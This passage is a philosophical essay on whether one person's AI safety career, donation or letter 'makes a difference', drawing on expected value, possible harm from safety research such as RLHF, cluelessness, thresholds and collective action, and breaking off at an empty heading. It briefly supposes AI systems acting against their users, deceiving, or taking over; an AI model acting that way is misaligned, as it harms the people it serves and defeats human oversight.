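Many people would rather save one life for certain than take a 1 in 63,000 chance of saving eight billion. They may say they don't want their efforts to come to nothing. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) argues that this wish can conflict with benevolence, which it defines as wanting the world to be better.

The conflict is obvious when someone wants credit for the result. Suppose Abdullah and Jacinta both see a child drowning, and there is room for only one rescuer. Abdullah would do it better, but Jacinta jumps in first because she wants to be the one who saves the child. Or suppose Jon is joining a rescue effort after a landslide. He hopes the disaster is severe because he would then save six people, although 14 would die. In a mild disaster, he would save two and one would die.

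Risk makes the conflict less obvious. In a simplified version of another of their examples, a coin flip decides how good the world will be, and a person can choose between two projects:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| World if the person does nothing | 10 | 0 |
| World with project A | 20 | 10 |
| World with project B | 10 | 21 |
| Difference made by A | 10 | 10 |
| Difference made by B | 0 | 21 |

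Someone who dislikes risk in the difference they make may choose A, because it guarantees a difference of 10. But anyone who cares only about how the world turns out would prefer B, because it gives the world an even chance of 10 or 21, while A gives it an even chance of 10 or 20.

Groups can lose out in the same way. Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project that saves two lives but does a little harm, or a risky one that saves either four lives or none. The risky projects are linked so that exactly one of them will succeed. If both people want to be sure of making a difference, they choose the safe projects, which together save four lives but do some harm. The risky projects would have saved four lives without the harm, though either Rio or Renzo would have saved no one.

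Greaves and colleagues suspect that people who want to have made a difference are often looking for meaning, and they doubt that it makes sense to look for meaning in benevolence while acting against it. They do not say that the desire itself is wrong. Their argument supports premise 3 against one common objection, since "I will probably achieve nothing" is a poor reason for a benevolent person to refuse a good gamble. But it also shows a problem with the usual claim that "you can make a difference". This wording appeals to the desire to have made a difference oneself, and one person's work on AI safety will almost certainly not satisfy that desire by preventing a catastrophe.

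### "Worth trying" and "you can make a difference"

If the premises hold in their modest form, with eight billion lives at stake and a small but not absurd chance, then the work is worth doing. Whether one person's efforts also "matter greatly" depends on what "matter" means.

People do say that precautions matter even when they change nothing, such as a pilot's checks on a flight where every system works, or a backup surgeon whom the hospital never calls. In this sense, an effort matters if there is good reason to make it, and a high expected value is a good reason. Premise 4 is then true of a typical AI safety career, provided the work does more good than harm.

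"You can make a difference" describes the backup surgeon less well. After an uneventful operation, we could tell her that she was right to be there, but not that she made a difference to the patient's survival. Before the operation, theSentence is true only in the sense that she might make one. As with the lottery ticket, higher stakes would raise the expected value of her being there but not her chance of making a difference.

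The same applies to AI. In the diminishing-returns model, a hundred people who join a field of 1,100 have a combined chance of about 0.15% of preventing a catastrophe. A speaker may be right to tell each of them that the work is worth trying, but if the speaker says they will make a difference to whether a catastrophe happens, there is about a 99.85% chance that this is false of all hundred.

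## The chance that a contribution does harm

"You can make a difference" is also true of someone who makes things worse, though most people take it to mean "you can make things better". A pharmacist who misreads a prescription makes a difference to the patient, and so does the colleague who catches the mistake. In a pharmacy, somebody usually finds out whether the patient was helped or harmed, but a person can work on AI safety for decades without learning whether they lowered the risk or raised it.

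Most models of a career's effect have no term for harm. Adding one gives

net expected effect = (chance of helping × benefit) − (chance of harming × harm)

Suppose a researcher has a 51% chance of lowering the probability of catastrophe by 50 microdooms and a 49% chance of raising it by 50. The expected reduction is 25.5 − 24.5, or one microdoom. That would save 8,000 lives in expectation, compared with 400,000 if the work were certain to help. With odds of 60 to 40, the expected reduction would be ten microdooms, but with odds of 49 to 51, the work would increase the expected risk by one microdoom.

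The sizes of the possible benefit and harm matter as well as their odds. If a contribution has a 51% chance of helping and a 49% chance of doing harm, its expected effect is negative if the harm would be just 5% larger than the benefit.

Milder doubts change the estimate much less. After a reader pointed out that the Pennsylvania student's estimate left out harm, the student suggested a 90% chance that doubling the field lowers the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%. A doubling would then lower the risk by 8% on average, rather than 10%. So the estimate depends heavily on how serious the reasons for expecting harm are.

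### Research that made AI easier to sell

The best-documented case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. *What just happened?*, an essay by someone who joined OpenAI in 2021, argues that safety-minded researchers did much to advance AI over the past decade, partly by developing this method. In one OpenAI test, people preferred the answers of a model trained with RLHF to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. OpenAI then used the method in ChatGPT, which grew faster than any earlier product and drew many billions of dollars into AI.

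Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, defends the research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argues that RLHF research had little commercial effect because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. He also expects safety researchers' accidental contribution to AI progress to be small, because they are a small fraction of the people in AI and mostly aren't trying to speed it up. He adds that holding RLHF back might have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then make faster, more abrupt progress once they realized what it could do.

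A reader replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and guessed that ChatGPT, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, advanced AI as much as $10 billion of extra research spending would have. Christiano's critics also noted that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers did little good by developing it first. This is right unless the researchers developed it differently from how others would have, because work that others would have done anyway does less good as well as less harm.

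There is fairly strong evidence that safety-minded people helped make AI profitable. It is less clear whether this made a catastrophe more likely, since that depends on how much sooner the products arrived and whether faster progress is more dangerous. Even *What just happened?* is uncertain whether speeding up AI was bad for the world. It concludes more firmly that people who tend to achieve the opposite of their stated goals should not have great power.

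### Races, false reassurance and crowding out

Safety research might also help reckless companies take the lead. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* argues that cautious companies adopt new safety measures and slow down, while reckless ones ignore them. The argument applies when regulation is weak, because strong rules would bind both kinds of company.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and now works at the AI developer Anthropic, gives a partial answer in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025). He told Wiblin that he hopes to develop safety measures that take so little time and money that competitors will copy them. Such measures would not slow a cautious company down. Wiblin doubted that every company would respond to pressure, since xAI carried on after its model Grok called itself Hitler. Karnofsky accepted that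 some companies would lag behind, but thought widespread modest precautions would still make the world much safer.

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne raise a more general worry in *AI Safety* (2024). If an AI system is bound to fail eventually, safety measures that only delay the failure until the system is more powerful make it worse. Similarly, a climber who is certain to fall is better off falling early, from a lower height. The argument does not hold if safety work has a good chance of preventing the failure altogether.

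Other critics worry about how weak research affects everyone else's work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting on the student's estimate, wrote that even nonsense is harmful because it takes up attention, and that people who exaggerate their progress encourage false hope. Another reader thought that studying today's models might crowd out longer-term work that matters more. Karnofsky similarly worries that a promising method might draw people away from another that would have worked, or lead them to think the problem is closer to being solved than it is.

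Defenders of the field reply that often the alternative is for nobody to think about a problem at all. In *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks*, a 2021 discussion of risks of suffering on a huge scale, the commenter steve2152 gave the example of a programmer's sign error that makes an AI pursue the opposite of its goal. It seems better for somebody to consider this beforehand than for nobody to. The commenter thought that safety research reduces such risks on balance, but did not claim to have a conclusive argument. The example applies best to neglected problems, and much less to a researcher who joins a crowded project or oversells a result.

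### "Worse than 51/49"

A 2026 essay that Luc Brinkman of Lens Academy co-wrote opens by saying that Karnofsky sees a 49% chance that his actions are making things worse. It adds that Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2025 for similar reasons. The 49% figure comes from the same interview with Wiblin. Asked whether the odds of doing good were nearer 60/40 or 51/49, Karnofsky said, "I tend to think it's worse than 51/49."

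The opening leaves out two qualifications. Karnofsky was talking about effects on the whole future, over billions of years, so some of his doubts were about whether preventing an AI takeover would be good, since a human dictator might cause more suffering or AIs might have better values than ours. Those doubts aren't about whether a person's work lowers the chance of a takeover. Wiblin had also suggested odds of 60 to 40 for how people in 20 to 50 years will see today's work, and Karnofsky accepted that those odds were more reasonable for work with a smaller scope.

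Wiblin also thought it overwhelmingly likely that any given piece of work would have no effect, so his 60 to 40 split applies only to work that does have an effect. If 99% of projects change nothing and the rest split 60 to 40, 0.6% of all projects help and 0.4% do harm.

All these odds are guesses, and experience is unlikely to improve them much. Brinkman's essay describes "hidden failure", in which a project has users, citations and funding but achieves nothing or makes things worse. A safety project can keep its supporters even if it fails, because neither they nor the people running it can see its effect on the risk, whereas a company with a useless product loses customers. Detecting a small difference in the odds also takes many observations. It takes about 10,000 tosses to tell a coin that lands heads 51% of the time from a fair one, and nobody has observed the final result of even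 one career in AI safety.

Karnofsky still thinks AI safety is probably the most important field to work in, but partly because of this uncertainty, he doesn't think it leads by several orders of magnitude. *When is AI safety research harmful?* also argues for carrying on, because stopping a research programme is much easier than starting one and people should keep the option open. A reader objected that programmes become hard to stop once people earn a living from them.

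### Simple and complex cluelessness

Every act has effects that nobody can foresee, whether or not it involves AI. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves distinguishes a harmless form of this problem from a more serious one.

Her example of simple cluelessness, the harmless form, is helping an old lady across the road. This delays both people by a few seconds, which delays others and eventually changes which children are conceived. A descendant of one of those children might become a murderous dictator. Such effects don't reliably cancel out. If an act has 10,000 independent effects of equal size, each as likely to be good as bad, their total is typically around 80 times as large as any one effect. But for every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. So the unforeseen effects add nothing to the expected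 value of helping her, even though they will probably outweigh the help itself.

In complex cluelessness, there are specific reasons to think that one option will have better long-term effects, different reasons to think that the other will, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves gives the example of donating to a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. The nets save children's lives, but they also affect the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. Because these arguments are not symmetrical, we can't simply put the odds at 50–50.

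One way to represent this state of mind is with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. In the earlier example with 50 microdooms, someone might find any chance of helping between 45% and 55% equally reasonable. The expected net effect then ranges from minus five to plus five microdooms. On the account Greaves finds most promising, there is no definite answer to whether such an act is the right choice.

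She is not sure how seriously to take the problem. Choosing a degree or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, and most people make such decisions without feeling paralysed. She also allows that a rational person may have to settle on one probability.

### A career, a donation and a letter

A research career fits the complex description well. A technique for making models follow instructions could prevent an AI from acting against its users, but it could also make the next model more profitable or help a small group of people use AI to seize power. Andrew Critch (2024) argues in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* that whether any technical field is helpful depends on how people apply it. Researchers can learn something about their own case by asking who will use their results and for what, but they will rarely be able to settle whether their work does more good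 than harm.

Whether a donation helps or harms depends mostly on the work it funds. Money for an organisation that tests models might help to expose a dangerous one, or might reassure the public about a model whose dangers the tests missed. Giving less reduces both the possible benefit and the possible harm, so a small donation is no more likely to help than a large one. Giving to a health charity instead avoids the arguments about AI, but the overall effects may also be hard to judge. Greaves used a health charity as an example of complex cluelessness.

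The effects of a letter to a legislator on the postman's schedule are a matter of simple cluelessness, but the effects of its message usually are not. A letter in favour of strict licensing for AI developers could make reckless development less likely while leaving a few companies with more power. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that nearly all policy work centralises or decentralises power, and so has close to a 50% chance of doing harm. Even a general warning could backfire if a legislator concludes that the country must build powerful AI before others do. A narrow request may be easier to judge. For example, a letter asking companies to report serious accidents would probably have a better than even chance of making the public better informed, though what the public would then do is less certain.

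All three are therefore cases of complex cluelessness, at least when judged by their effect on the whole future. Some careers, donations and letters still have clearer reasons in their favour than others, so they aren't all equally good.

### What uncertain direction does to each reading

The possibility reading is still true, but "you can make things worse" is almost as accurate as "you can make things better". The researcher with odds of 51 to 49 has a 25.5 in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 24.5 in a million chance of causing one.

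The contribution reading can also be true of harmful work, such as the first aid that damaged a parent's spine. Someone who worked on RLHF may have helped cause a good outcome and still have made it less likely by speeding up the AI race.

Uncertainty about whether work helps or harms damages the expected-value reading most. If a newcomer's work could move the risk by 16 microdooms either way and the odds of helping were known to be 51 to 49, the expected effect would be a reduction of 0.32 microdooms, or about 2,600 lives saved, which is still far more than the three saved by Lewis's average doctor. But if any estimate of the chance of helping from 45% to 55% is equally reasonable, the expected effect could be anywhere from 1.6 microdooms of harm to 1.6 of benefit, and it is unclear whether the claim is true on this reading. Anyone who tells newcomers that their work matters in this sense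 needs a reason to think that their particular work is more likely to help than to harm. Choosing the work carefully can also matter more than doing more of it. Raising the chance of helping from 51% to 55% makes the expected effect five times as large, while working twice as hard only doubles it.

The likely-effect reading can still be true of an intermediate result, such as getting a bill passed, but the bill might raise the risk.

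The claim may be more accurate about people's efforts collectively, because individual mistakes can average out. Wiblin found it hard to believe that doubling every kind of safety work would have only a 51% chance of helping, and Karnofsky agreed that the chance would probably be higher. If 1,100 people each have a 51% chance of helping, independently and by equal amounts, there is about a 74% chance that more of them help than harm. With 10,000 people, the chance is about 98%. But people who share a mistaken theory do not err independently, so adding more of them can make the mistake bigger. According to *What just happened?*, safety-minded researchers at competing companies justified speeding up AI by arguing that someone else would do it anyway, when the most likely "someone else" was often another safety-minded researcher using the same argument.

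## What follows for one person from what many can do together

Wiblin's claim that the public could have an enormous effect on AI is about millions of people. It doesn't follow that any one of them could have that effect, just as an orchestra's ability to play a symphony doesn't mean the second oboist can play one alone. A reader may still make this mistake by taking "we can change this together" to mean "I can change this".

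It also does not follow that each person can at least affect the result. Suppose a law needs the votes of 60 out of 100 senators. Any 60 senators can pass it together. But if 80 are certain to vote for it, one of them could stay home without changing the result, and if only 30 will vote for it, a thirty-first vote would not pass it. The opposite inference also fails, since in both cases enough senators acting together could change the result even though no single senator could.

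Dividing a group's effect by its size doesn't show how much difference one member makes. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) gives the example of five people who save 25 lives when four of them would have been enough. An equal share is five lives each, but a fifth person who joins saves no one extra, because the other four would have saved all 25. Someone who mistook the equal share for their own effect would join the group even if they could have saved a different person by going elsewhere, and that person would die needlessly.

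To infer "you can" from "we can", we have to know how separate acts combine to produce the result and what the other people are likely to do.

### Free riders and moral arithmetic

The best-known obstacle to joint action is the free-rider problem, in which people leave the contributing to others because they benefit whether or not they contribute. Suppose 10,000 townspeople could each pay $100 towards a flood barrier. Every $100 makes the barrier slightly higher and prevents $500 of damage, spread evenly over the town. If everyone pays, each person ends up $400 better off. But a single payment saves the payer only five cents, so a selfish resident keeps the $100, and if all the residents are selfish, the town gets no barrier.

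A resident who cared equally about everyone in town would pay, because preventing $500 of damage is worth more than $100. People who want to prevent an AI catastrophe for everyone's sake may be equally willing to contribute, but they may doubt that their contribution prevents any damage. Nefsky calls this the problem of collective impact. She usually discusses it with examples such as driving and flying, but in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* she points out that it also applies to activism. A great many signatures could change a government's decision, yet it is hard to believe that one more or less would.

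Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that such doubts often rest on bad arithmetic. One mistake is to treat a very small chance of a very large benefit as no chance at all. *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021), a blog post by the philosopher Richard Chappell, calls this the "rounding to zero" fallacy. (People who discount small probabilities on principle would not accept that it is one.)

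Another mistake is to ignore effects that are too small to notice. Parfit imagined 10,000 men suffering from thirst in a desert and 10,000 people nearby, each with a pint of water. They can pour their pints into a cart, and the men will share the water equally. One pint gives each man an extra drop, too little for him to feel any better. But all the pints together relieve the men's thirst. Parfit thought benefits can count even if nobody perceives them.

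Kagan doubts this about pain, because it is hard to see how a pain could get worse without feeling worse. He argues instead that some small acts must make a noticeable difference. A torture machine might have 1,000 switches, each of which raises the current very slightly. The victim says he is not in pain when all the switches are off, and says he is when they are all on. If we ask him after each switch, his answer has to change somewhere, so at least one switch makes a difference he can report. On this view, an act that seems to have a tiny effect really has a small chance of a noticeable one.

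Nefsky is not convinced by Kagan's reasoning, which resembles the ancient paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, although removing all of them does. Venkatesh (2023) explains in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* that Nefsky thinks this is a puzzle for everybody to solve and doesn't prove that there is a sharp boundary. The dispute matters less for votes and treaties, which usually have a definite threshold, than for something like the public mood.

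### Acts that trigger a result

Where there are thresholds, Kagan has a simple argument that individual acts matter. Suppose that a ministry counts its letters about AI in thousands, and spends another $1,000 on testing AI models for every full thousand it receives. A letter then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering $1,000 of spending:

1/1,000 × $1,000 = $1

The letter will probably achieve nothing, but its expected effect is the same as if the ministry spent an extra dollar every time someone wrote.

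Kagan's example is a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. A shopper who buys one chicken has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order of 25, so the expected effect is one chicken. The shopper doesn't need to know the size of the crate. If it holds T chickens, the chance of causing an order is 1 in T and the order is for T chickens, so the expected effect is always about one.

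Kagan shows that whether one person's letter makes a difference depends on the final number of letters, not on the order in which they arrive. If the ministry receives exactly 3,000 letters, any of the 3,000 writers could have reduced its spending by not writing. If it receives 3,400, no single writer could have, including the person who sent the three-thousandth, because the next letter would have taken its place.

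The argument holds only if the effect of crossing a threshold is about as large as the number of acts it takes, and the person has no special information about the total. Kagan imagines that someone phones a shopper with reliable news that 66 other people will buy chickens that day. The shopper's purchase would make 67, which is not a multiple of 25, so its expected effect is zero. Kagan considers such calls rare. If he is right, the expected-value reading of "you can make a difference" is often true of small acts, even though the likely-effect reading is false.

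### The chance of casting a decisive vote

Elections are the threshold case for which we have the best estimates. In a US presidential election, one vote decides the result only if the voter's state is necessary for victory in the electoral college and the other votes there are tied. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) multiplies these two probabilities, using state forecasts from a week before the 2008 election. The average American voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding that election. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, the chance was about 1 in 10 million.

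The odds that one vote will decide a US presidential election depend heavily on place and year. *chance vote will decide election* (2016) put them at 1 in a million where a vote counted most that year, 1 in 2 million in Nevada, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and 1 in 5 million in Maine. In states such as Oklahoma and Vermont, a voter had effectively no chance of affecting the electoral college.

Even the average chance of deciding an election can be worth taking. Suppose the better candidate would be worth $100 to each of 300 million Americans, or $30 billion. A vote with a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election is then worth $500 in expectation, and one with a 1 in 10 million chance is worth $3,000. If a voter has only a 60% chance of being right about which candidate is better, and would do as much harm by being wrong as good by being right, the $500 falls to $100.

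*A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024) reports a more general argument by Toby Ord. He assumes only that the probabilities of different vote shares rise to a single peak and then fall, and shows that unless the result is a foregone conclusion, the chance of being decisive can't be much lower than one divided by the number of voters. An election with a million voters, in which the underdog has a 10% chance of winning, shows roughly why. The underdog could win with about 500,000 different vote totals. If these were all equally likely, each would have a probability of 1 in 5 million. But a narrow win for the underdog is more likely than a landslide, so an exact tie has at least about that probability.

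Some models give far lower figures. If we knew that each of the million voters had exactly a 51% chance of choosing the favourite, independently of the others, the probability of a tie would be about 1 in 10⁹⁰. Nobody has such precise knowledge before a real election. The two answers differ only in how much we assume a person knows about what everyone else will do.

### Buffers

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences response*, argues that people often know enough to be sure that their act won't trigger anything. His example is a man who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month and sells them online. For years he has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 a month, and a neighbour buys the rest cheaply to burn in a stove. If he sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next.

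There is therefore a real threshold, at which one sale triggers 5,000 more shirts. For a purchase to add one shirt in expectation, it would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of bringing the month's sales to exactly 18,001. Judging by the seller's records, the chance is far smaller. If monthly sales followed a bell curve with a mean of 15,000 and a standard deviation of 500, for example, the chance would be about 1 in 80 billion, and the purchase would add about 0.00000006 shirts in expectation.

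The gap between normal sales and the threshold is a buffer. Budolfson sees similar buffers throughout the economy. Supermarkets always have some unsold meat that ends up as dog food, so one purchase more or less may never affect a farm. Turning off the lights at home lowers the demand for electricity by an amount that power stations can't detect. He argues that a small buffer, if it is reliable, can absorb one person's act as well as a large buffer can.

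Kagan allowed an exception for cases where someone knows how many others will act. Budolfson argues that people normally have some such knowledge, so we can't infer from "1,000 acts trigger an effect" that "each act has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering it." Legislators' offices could have buffers too. If an office gets about 50 letters a week on AI and its staff would alert the legislator only at 5,000, one more letter has almost no chance of triggering an alert. The expected-value reading could then be false for one letter, at least if we count only its chance of triggering an alert, even though the collective reading is true for 5,000 people.

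Chappell replies that this doesn't create a conflict between what is worthwhile for each person and for the group. He compares B, the number of extra people needed to get through the buffer, with C, the number who would act if they had good reason to. If B is larger than C, the whole group would fail, so its members are no more effective together than alone. If C is at least as large as B, nobody can be so confident that the buffer will hold.

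In the T-shirt example, B is about 3,000. If only 500 more people could ever want a shirt, production won't change even if they all buy one. Suppose instead that 10,000 more people might want one, and that any number of them, from none to all, is equally likely to buy. Each purchase then has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being decisive, and its expected effect is half a shirt.

But the people who would act if they had good reason to may far outnumber those who will act. If each of those 10,000 people has only a 1% chance of buying a shirt, about 100 will buy one and the buffer is safe. Chappell was defending consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results, against the charge that people who all follow it could together bring about something bad. In that debate, he can assume that everyone in the group does what the theory recommends, but someone deciding whether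 to sign a petition has to estimate what other people will really do.

### When others would do it anyway

An act can also make no difference because someone else would have done the same thing. Venkatesh calls this pre-emption and illustrates it with George, a chemist from an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams. George is offered a job in chemical weapons research and knows that if he refuses, another scientist will certainly take it and do equivalent work. The work has a large effect and no buffer absorbs it, but the expected difference between accepting and refusing is still zero.

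Pre-emption is usually partial. Under some climate schemes, for example, companies have to buy permits to emit carbon dioxide, and a permit that one company no longer needs goes to another. Not all emissions require permits, so someone who emits a tonne less probably reduces the world total, but by less than a tonne. In AI safety, the student from Pennsylvania made a similar adjustment by counting only 30% of a career's contribution.

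Competition can produce the same pattern. Venkatesh describes clothing manufacturers who would lose business to harsher rivals if they paid their workers more. An AI company that slows down for safety could likewise lose its position to a less careful one. Slowing down might achieve very little alone but a great deal under an agreement that bound all its competitors, so we can't infer one company's effect from what the companies could do together.

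Sometimes an act only brings a result forward. Nefsky discusses the argument that if one car trip pushes emissions over a dangerous level, other people's trips would have done so a moment later anyway. Similarly, if a petition gains 10,000 signatures a day, each signature brings the millionth forward by about nine seconds. The exception is when the total would otherwise stop just short of the threshold. If the petition would otherwise close with 999,999 signatures, one more decides whether it reaches a million.

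In all these cases, the contribution reading can still be true. The person who supplies the millionth signature is one of the causes of the petition's success, even if many others were waiting to sign. But pre-emption removes the counterfactual difference, since one of the others would have signed instead.

### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky thinks it is a mistake to focus on making a difference. Someone who votes in a large election may feel that their vote helps to elect a candidate, without expecting the result to come down to one vote. She believes this voter is getting something right, because an act can help to bring about a result even if the result would have been the same without it.

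She does not think that every cause of a result helps, however. Suppose that an act of a certain type could be part of what causes a result. On her account, the act could help if and only if this condition holds at the time of the act:

*It is possible that the result will not happen, at least partly because too few acts of that type take place.*

The result must therefore be possible but not guaranteed, and a shortage of such acts must be one thing that could prevent it. In *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Fanciullo recounts her example of a driver who puts extra money in a parking meter that is already paid up until six o'clock, when parking becomes free. The time on the meter is one reason the driver gets no ticket when the police come by. But the driver was never at risk of a ticket for lack of money in the meter, so the extra coins did not help.

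Pouring a pint into the water cart meets the condition if it is uncertain whether enough other people will add theirs. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, calls this case open. She contrasts it with a closed case, in which a perfectly reliable machine will fill whatever space is left in the cart. A pint is then useless, although it may still be part of the water that the men drink.

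On Nefsky's account, people can be very likely to help even when they are almost certain not to make a difference. *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits* (Nye, Youngman and Williams, 2024) illustrates this with a vote for a presidential candidate who has a 50% chance of winning. The vote has about a 50% chance of helping to elect the candidate, but an average chance of only 1 in 60 million of being decisive. Nefsky's account therefore supports a demanding version of the contribution reading, in which a person's act has to be a cause that was not superfluous, but it does not support the likely-effect reading.

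In her 2023 paper, Nefsky also explains why joining in is not enough. Three people, A, B and C, meet two starving hikers near a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. A has $5, B has $10 and C has a quarter. A and B together can buy three bars. If C adds the quarter, the total is $15.25, which still buys only three. C has taken part in the purchase, but Nefsky sees no moral reason to do so if that is all C achieves. She adds that if taking part were what mattered, someone with a pint of water could pour in a single drop and keep the rest.

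The same applies to invitations to "be part of" a movement for AI safety. A person can join a movement and feel loyal to it without doing anything its success could depend on, so being a member doesn't make it true that their efforts matter.

### How much helping is worth

Fanciullo tests Nefsky's condition by replacing the other people at the water cart with machines. Suppose a single machine will add either 9,999 pints or none, and you have the last pint. Pouring it in seems pointless, because the men will get either plenty of water or almost none whatever you do. Yet they might stay thirsty partly for lack of water, so the condition appears to be met.

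Nefsky could answer that a machine does not act, so there is no shortage of acts. But if 9,999 separate machines were each as likely to add a pint as a person would have been, the odds and the effect of your pint would be the same as with people. This answer would still give you a reason to add your pint only if the others were people. Fanciullo also imagines 9,999 selfish people on a slippery floor who may fall and spill their water into the cart by accident. Spilling is an act of sorts, so this case meets the condition again. He suspects that if the other contributors matter at all, they matter because of what they intend. He admits that this part of his argument rests on intuition, and readers who see nothing odd about his cases can resist it.

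A more practical problem is deciding which acts are of the same type, an objection that Nye and colleagues discuss and credit to Asker. If the type is "putting money in the machine", C's quarter seems to help as much as B's $10, because the hikers could go hungry for lack of money. If each amount is its own type, the quarter no longer counts. For AI, a type as broad as "doing something about AI risk" would include clicking "like" on a post, so nearly everyone who hears an efficacy claim could help in that sense.

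Helping can also be a weak reason to act. Nefsky accepts that the reason is stronger when the result is more important, when the act plays a larger part in causing it, and when the chance of success is closer to 50%. An act that plays a tiny part in a campaign that is almost certain to fail would therefore count for little, much as it would in a calculation of expected value.

Nye and colleagues think that even these allowances are not enough, because they can lead people to join an effort where they can't make a difference. In one of their examples, you can help to organise a trade union on either the day shift or the night shift. The day shift needs three organisers. Three other workers will come forward if a childcare bill passes, which has a 50% chance; otherwise none will. Your help there would be either unnecessary or insufficient. The night shift needs four organisers, and you have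 a 50% chance of persuading three workers to join you. The night shift is clearly the better choice, because you have a 50% chance of making the difference there. But Nefsky's condition does not rule out the day shift, because success there is just as uncertain and the effort could fail for lack of organisers.

They conclude that, other things being equal, the strength of a person's reasons to contribute must be proportional to the expected benefits of doing so, which they call the proportionality requirement. It also explains why a volunteer should usually choose a close local race over a more important one that the better candidate is sure to win.

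Nye and colleagues keep the idea of helping, but suggest measuring how much an act helped by how easily it could have made the difference, which resembles Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. On this measure, a vote has a 50% chance of helping the candidate to win, but only to a minute degree. This seems the most accurate way to use Nefsky's idea in an efficacy claim. "You can help" may be true of many people, but to know how much their help is worth, they still need to know their chance of making a difference.

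### A treaty that needs a critical mass

Suppose a government will support a treaty on advanced AI only if at least a million people contact their representatives about it by a certain date, and that the treaty would lower the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, saving 80 million lives in expectation. These figures are invented, and real politicians probably respond less mechanically, but the example shows how much the effect of one message depends on all the others.

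| How many others will write | Chance that one message decides the result | Expected lives saved | Could the message help, on Nefsky's account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number from 500,000 to 1.5 million, all equally likely | 1 in 1 million | 80 | Yes |
| Probably about 200,000, with a 1% chance that the forecast is wrong and any number up to 2 million is equally likely | 1 in 200 million | 0.4 | Yes |
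| Certainly 200,000 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Certainly 2 million | 0 | 0 | No |

Kagan's argument holds exactly in the first row. A message saves 80 lives in expectation, which is one person's equal share of what a million people would achieve. Sending it would be worth far more than the few minutes it takes.

The second row has a large buffer, as Budolfson would expect, and the message is worth 200 times less. It still has some value only because the forecast might be wrong. Someone as sure of the total as the person in the third row would have no reason to write for the sake of this treaty. Ord's argument about elections suggests that people should rarely be that sure, though Budolfson's examples suggest that they sometimes can be.

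If two million other people send messages, the person who writes is one of the causes of the government's decision, so the contribution reading is true. But the message makes no difference, and because success was guaranteed, it does not help in Nefsky's sense either. The collective reading is true in every row, provided the claim is addressed to at least a million people, so a speaker who knows only that "we can do this together" does not know which row the listener is in.

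People can also change how many others act. In the first row, an organiser who brings in 1,000 people who would not have written has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding the result. In the third row, even 1,000 extra messages would leave the total nearly 800,000 short. But a movement usually has to pass through that stage to reach the first row, and early supporters may matter mainly because they recruit later ones. Recruiting makes a difference only if the recruits would not have joined anyway.

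A treaty has further thresholds after this one. Several governments may have to agree before any of them is willing to stop building powerful AI, because each fears that the others would continue. They also face a free-rider problem, since a country that kept building while the others held back would still get some of the extra safety.

### Research that accumulates

The value of research depends less on what other people do at the same time. A petition that gets too few signatures by its closing date may achieve nothing, but others can still build on a useful result about how to control AI systems later.

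Safety work can still have a threshold. Suppose that making advanced AI safe takes 11,000 person-years of research and 1,100 people are working on it, so they will finish in ten years. One more person working for the whole period would bring the finish forward by about three days. Those days matter only if dangerous AI would arrive during them. If it is equally likely to arrive on any day in the next 20 years, there is about a 1 in 2,200 chance that it would. If dangerous AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe when it arrives before the work is done, the extra person lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 45 in a million, or 45 microdooms.

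This is Kagan's argument applied to days instead of chickens. It supports the expected-value reading, even though somebody else would have done the newcomer's share of the work three days later. But the model leaves out buffers. Finishing sooner changes nothing if developers ignore the research, or if companies would have solved the problem anyway for commercial reasons.

It also treats all the work as equally useful. If returns diminish, as in the earlier model, a newcomer adds much less than an equal share of what the field achieves, even with no buffer and no pre-emption.

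Nefsky's condition is easy to meet here. The problem could remain unsolved, and a shortage of research could be part of the reason, so a competent researcher can help. It is less clear whether a particular project helps, because of the difficulty about types of act. There may be too little research on how to detect deception by AI systems and more than enough on a popular benchmark. "Research is needed" would then be true, but another paper on the benchmark would be like C's quarter.

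Other people's efforts affect the two kinds of work differently. A message in favour of a treaty has the best chance of deciding the result when the number of other supporters will probably be close to the threshold, and almost none when very few people care. A researcher in a field with diminishing returns adds the most when few others are working on the problem. Someone who expects the public to stay indifferent therefore has less reason to think one more signature matters, but this gives them no reason to doubt the value of research.

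## What one letter, signature or conversation achieves

Political scientists can test by experiment whether a letter changes a politician's vote. They pick legislators at random, get constituents to contact them, and compare their votes with those of legislators who were left alone. Because the selection is random, the two groups should otherwise be alike, so the gap between their votes estimates the difference the messages made.

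### Two experiments in state legislatures

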